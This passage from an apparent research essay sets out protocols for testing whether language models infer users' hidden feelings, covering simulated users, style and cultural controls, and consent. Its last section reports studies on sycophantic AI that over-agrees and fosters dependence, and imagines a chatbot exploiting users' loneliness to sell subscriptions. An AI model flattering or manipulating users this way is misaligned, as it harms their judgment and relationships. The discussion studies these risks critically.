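A simulated feeling is a valid standard for some questions, such as whether a model can discover a feeling the user hasn't stated. If researchers decide that a simulated user is secretly sad, then sadness is the correct answer. They can give many simulated users the same opening message but different hidden feelings, including unusual ones, so that the most common guess is often wrong. This tests whether a model looks for information about the individual.

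Doing well with simulated users doesn't show that a model would understand real people, who may hint at sadness in ways that no simulation does. The model might also do well because it shares the simulation's assumptions about how sad people write. To check, researchers could build simulated users from some of the private records and have the same models talk to both the simulations and the people they are based on. If the models make similar mistakes with both, simulations would be a reasonable way to screen new models. Simulations are also safer for testing crises, because a bad reply can't hurt anyone.

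### Length, style and culture

Raters may take a longer reply as a sign of effort, so the replies they compare should be about equally long. Giving models a word limit may not be enough. Gueorguieva and colleagues set a limit of 150 words, but GPT-4 Turbo's replies averaged 234. Researchers may need to discard replies that are too long and ask for new ones, even if this makes the results less typical of ordinary use.

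Style is harder to control. An editor could rewrite every reply in the same voice, but might add warmth or correct a misunderstanding. Running the test on both the original and edited replies would show whether the results depend on style. One group of raters should score warmth and another should score understanding, so that a rater's impression of one doesn't affect their score for the other.

The typical profile has to come from people whose cultural background is similar to that of the person who wrote the message. If researchers compared Japanese users with an American profile, a model that knew only how Japanese people usually feel in that situation would beat the baseline and appear to understand individuals. Researchers should also collect messages in people's first language and let them describe feelings that the list leaves out. A literal translation of a warm reply may sound cold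 or intrusive, so local raters should check how warm each translation sounds before the main test.

Results in one language may not apply to another. Ye and colleagues worked mainly in Chinese, and Qwen3-235B had the highest average score of the 20 models they tested. They suggest this may be partly because its developers trained it mainly on Chinese.

### Consent and privacy

A private record contains things someone chose to leave out of their message, so a leak could do more harm than if only the message leaked. Participants should know which companies' models will process their messages, and should agree separately to any publication. Some tests don't require sending anything to a company. Uzun, for example, ran both models locally. Messages also describe partners, bosses and friends who haven't agreed to take part, so researchers should remove details that identify them. But even a small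 edit could remove the clue that explains a feeling, so the participant should check that the edited message still means the same thing.

Because some participants may receive a reply that is deliberately cold or wrong, researchers should warn them that some replies will be poor and let them stop at any point. Ye and colleagues explained the risks to participants, paid them 50 yuan an hour and promised confidentiality. From more than 600 applicants, they chose 50 who met requirements that included psychological stability. Screening for stability is a sensible precaution, but the results may not apply to people in crisis, whom a misunderstanding could harm most.

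### Does a good reply have to state what it inferred?

A friend who understands that the promoted user is sad might ask, "What would you miss most?" Naming her sadness could sound clinical, and some people don't want anyone to name a feeling they have kept to themselves. Lv and colleagues allowed for this by telling their AI judge that a reply didn't have to identify the user's emotion, as long as the reply's tone and wording suited that emotion.

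The protocol handles this by collecting the inference separately. Judges should check whether the reply fits the person's feelings and wishes, and shouldn't mark it down for not naming them. The question "What would you miss most?" fits the promoted user's record well, while tips for first-time managers fit it badly, though neither reply mentions a feeling.

This doesn't show whether the inference on the form influenced the reply. Researchers could give the model the correct private record, with the person's permission, and ask it to reply again. If the new reply fits much better, the main problem was the model's incorrect inference about the person. If the reply hardly changes, the model has trouble using the information it's given, and better inferences alone wouldn't help.

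### Could these tests make manipulation easier?

Batson's example of the skilled negotiator shows that understanding someone can help you exploit them. A chatbot that recognizes a user's loneliness could encourage them to call a friend or keep them talking in order to sell a subscription. The private records would be ideal for training a chatbot to do either.

Chatbots can also influence people without understanding them well. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) explains that people tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, so training on those ratings rewards agreement. In one experiment for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model. Those whose model took their side too readily became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the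 relationship. Optimizing a model for perceived empathy therefore has risks.

Better understanding could reduce some of this flattery. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes earlier work that made models less sycophantic by adjusting internal activity linked to assumptions about the user, such as that the user wants validation. If a user's record shows that she wants honest advice, the protocol would count the assumption that she wants validation as a mistake. But some users do want validation, even when they have behaved badly, and a model that recognized this could flatter them more effectively. Judges should therefore also consider whether giving someone what they want would harm them or anyone else. The training method in the same paper takes a similar approach, using the judgments of simulated stakeholders.

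The objection is stronger against training models on the records than against testing models with them. Without such tests, the public wouldn't know how well commercial chatbots can read their users, while companies could still find out from their own data. An independent group could keep the records private, run the tests itself and publish only the scores. It could also test what models do with their inferences, for example by telling a model to sell something and checking whether it presses harder when a user seems lonely. Developers might still train models to get higher scores, and they could collect similar data even if the test messages stayed secret. Preventing misuse would take limits on how companies use what their models infer about people.
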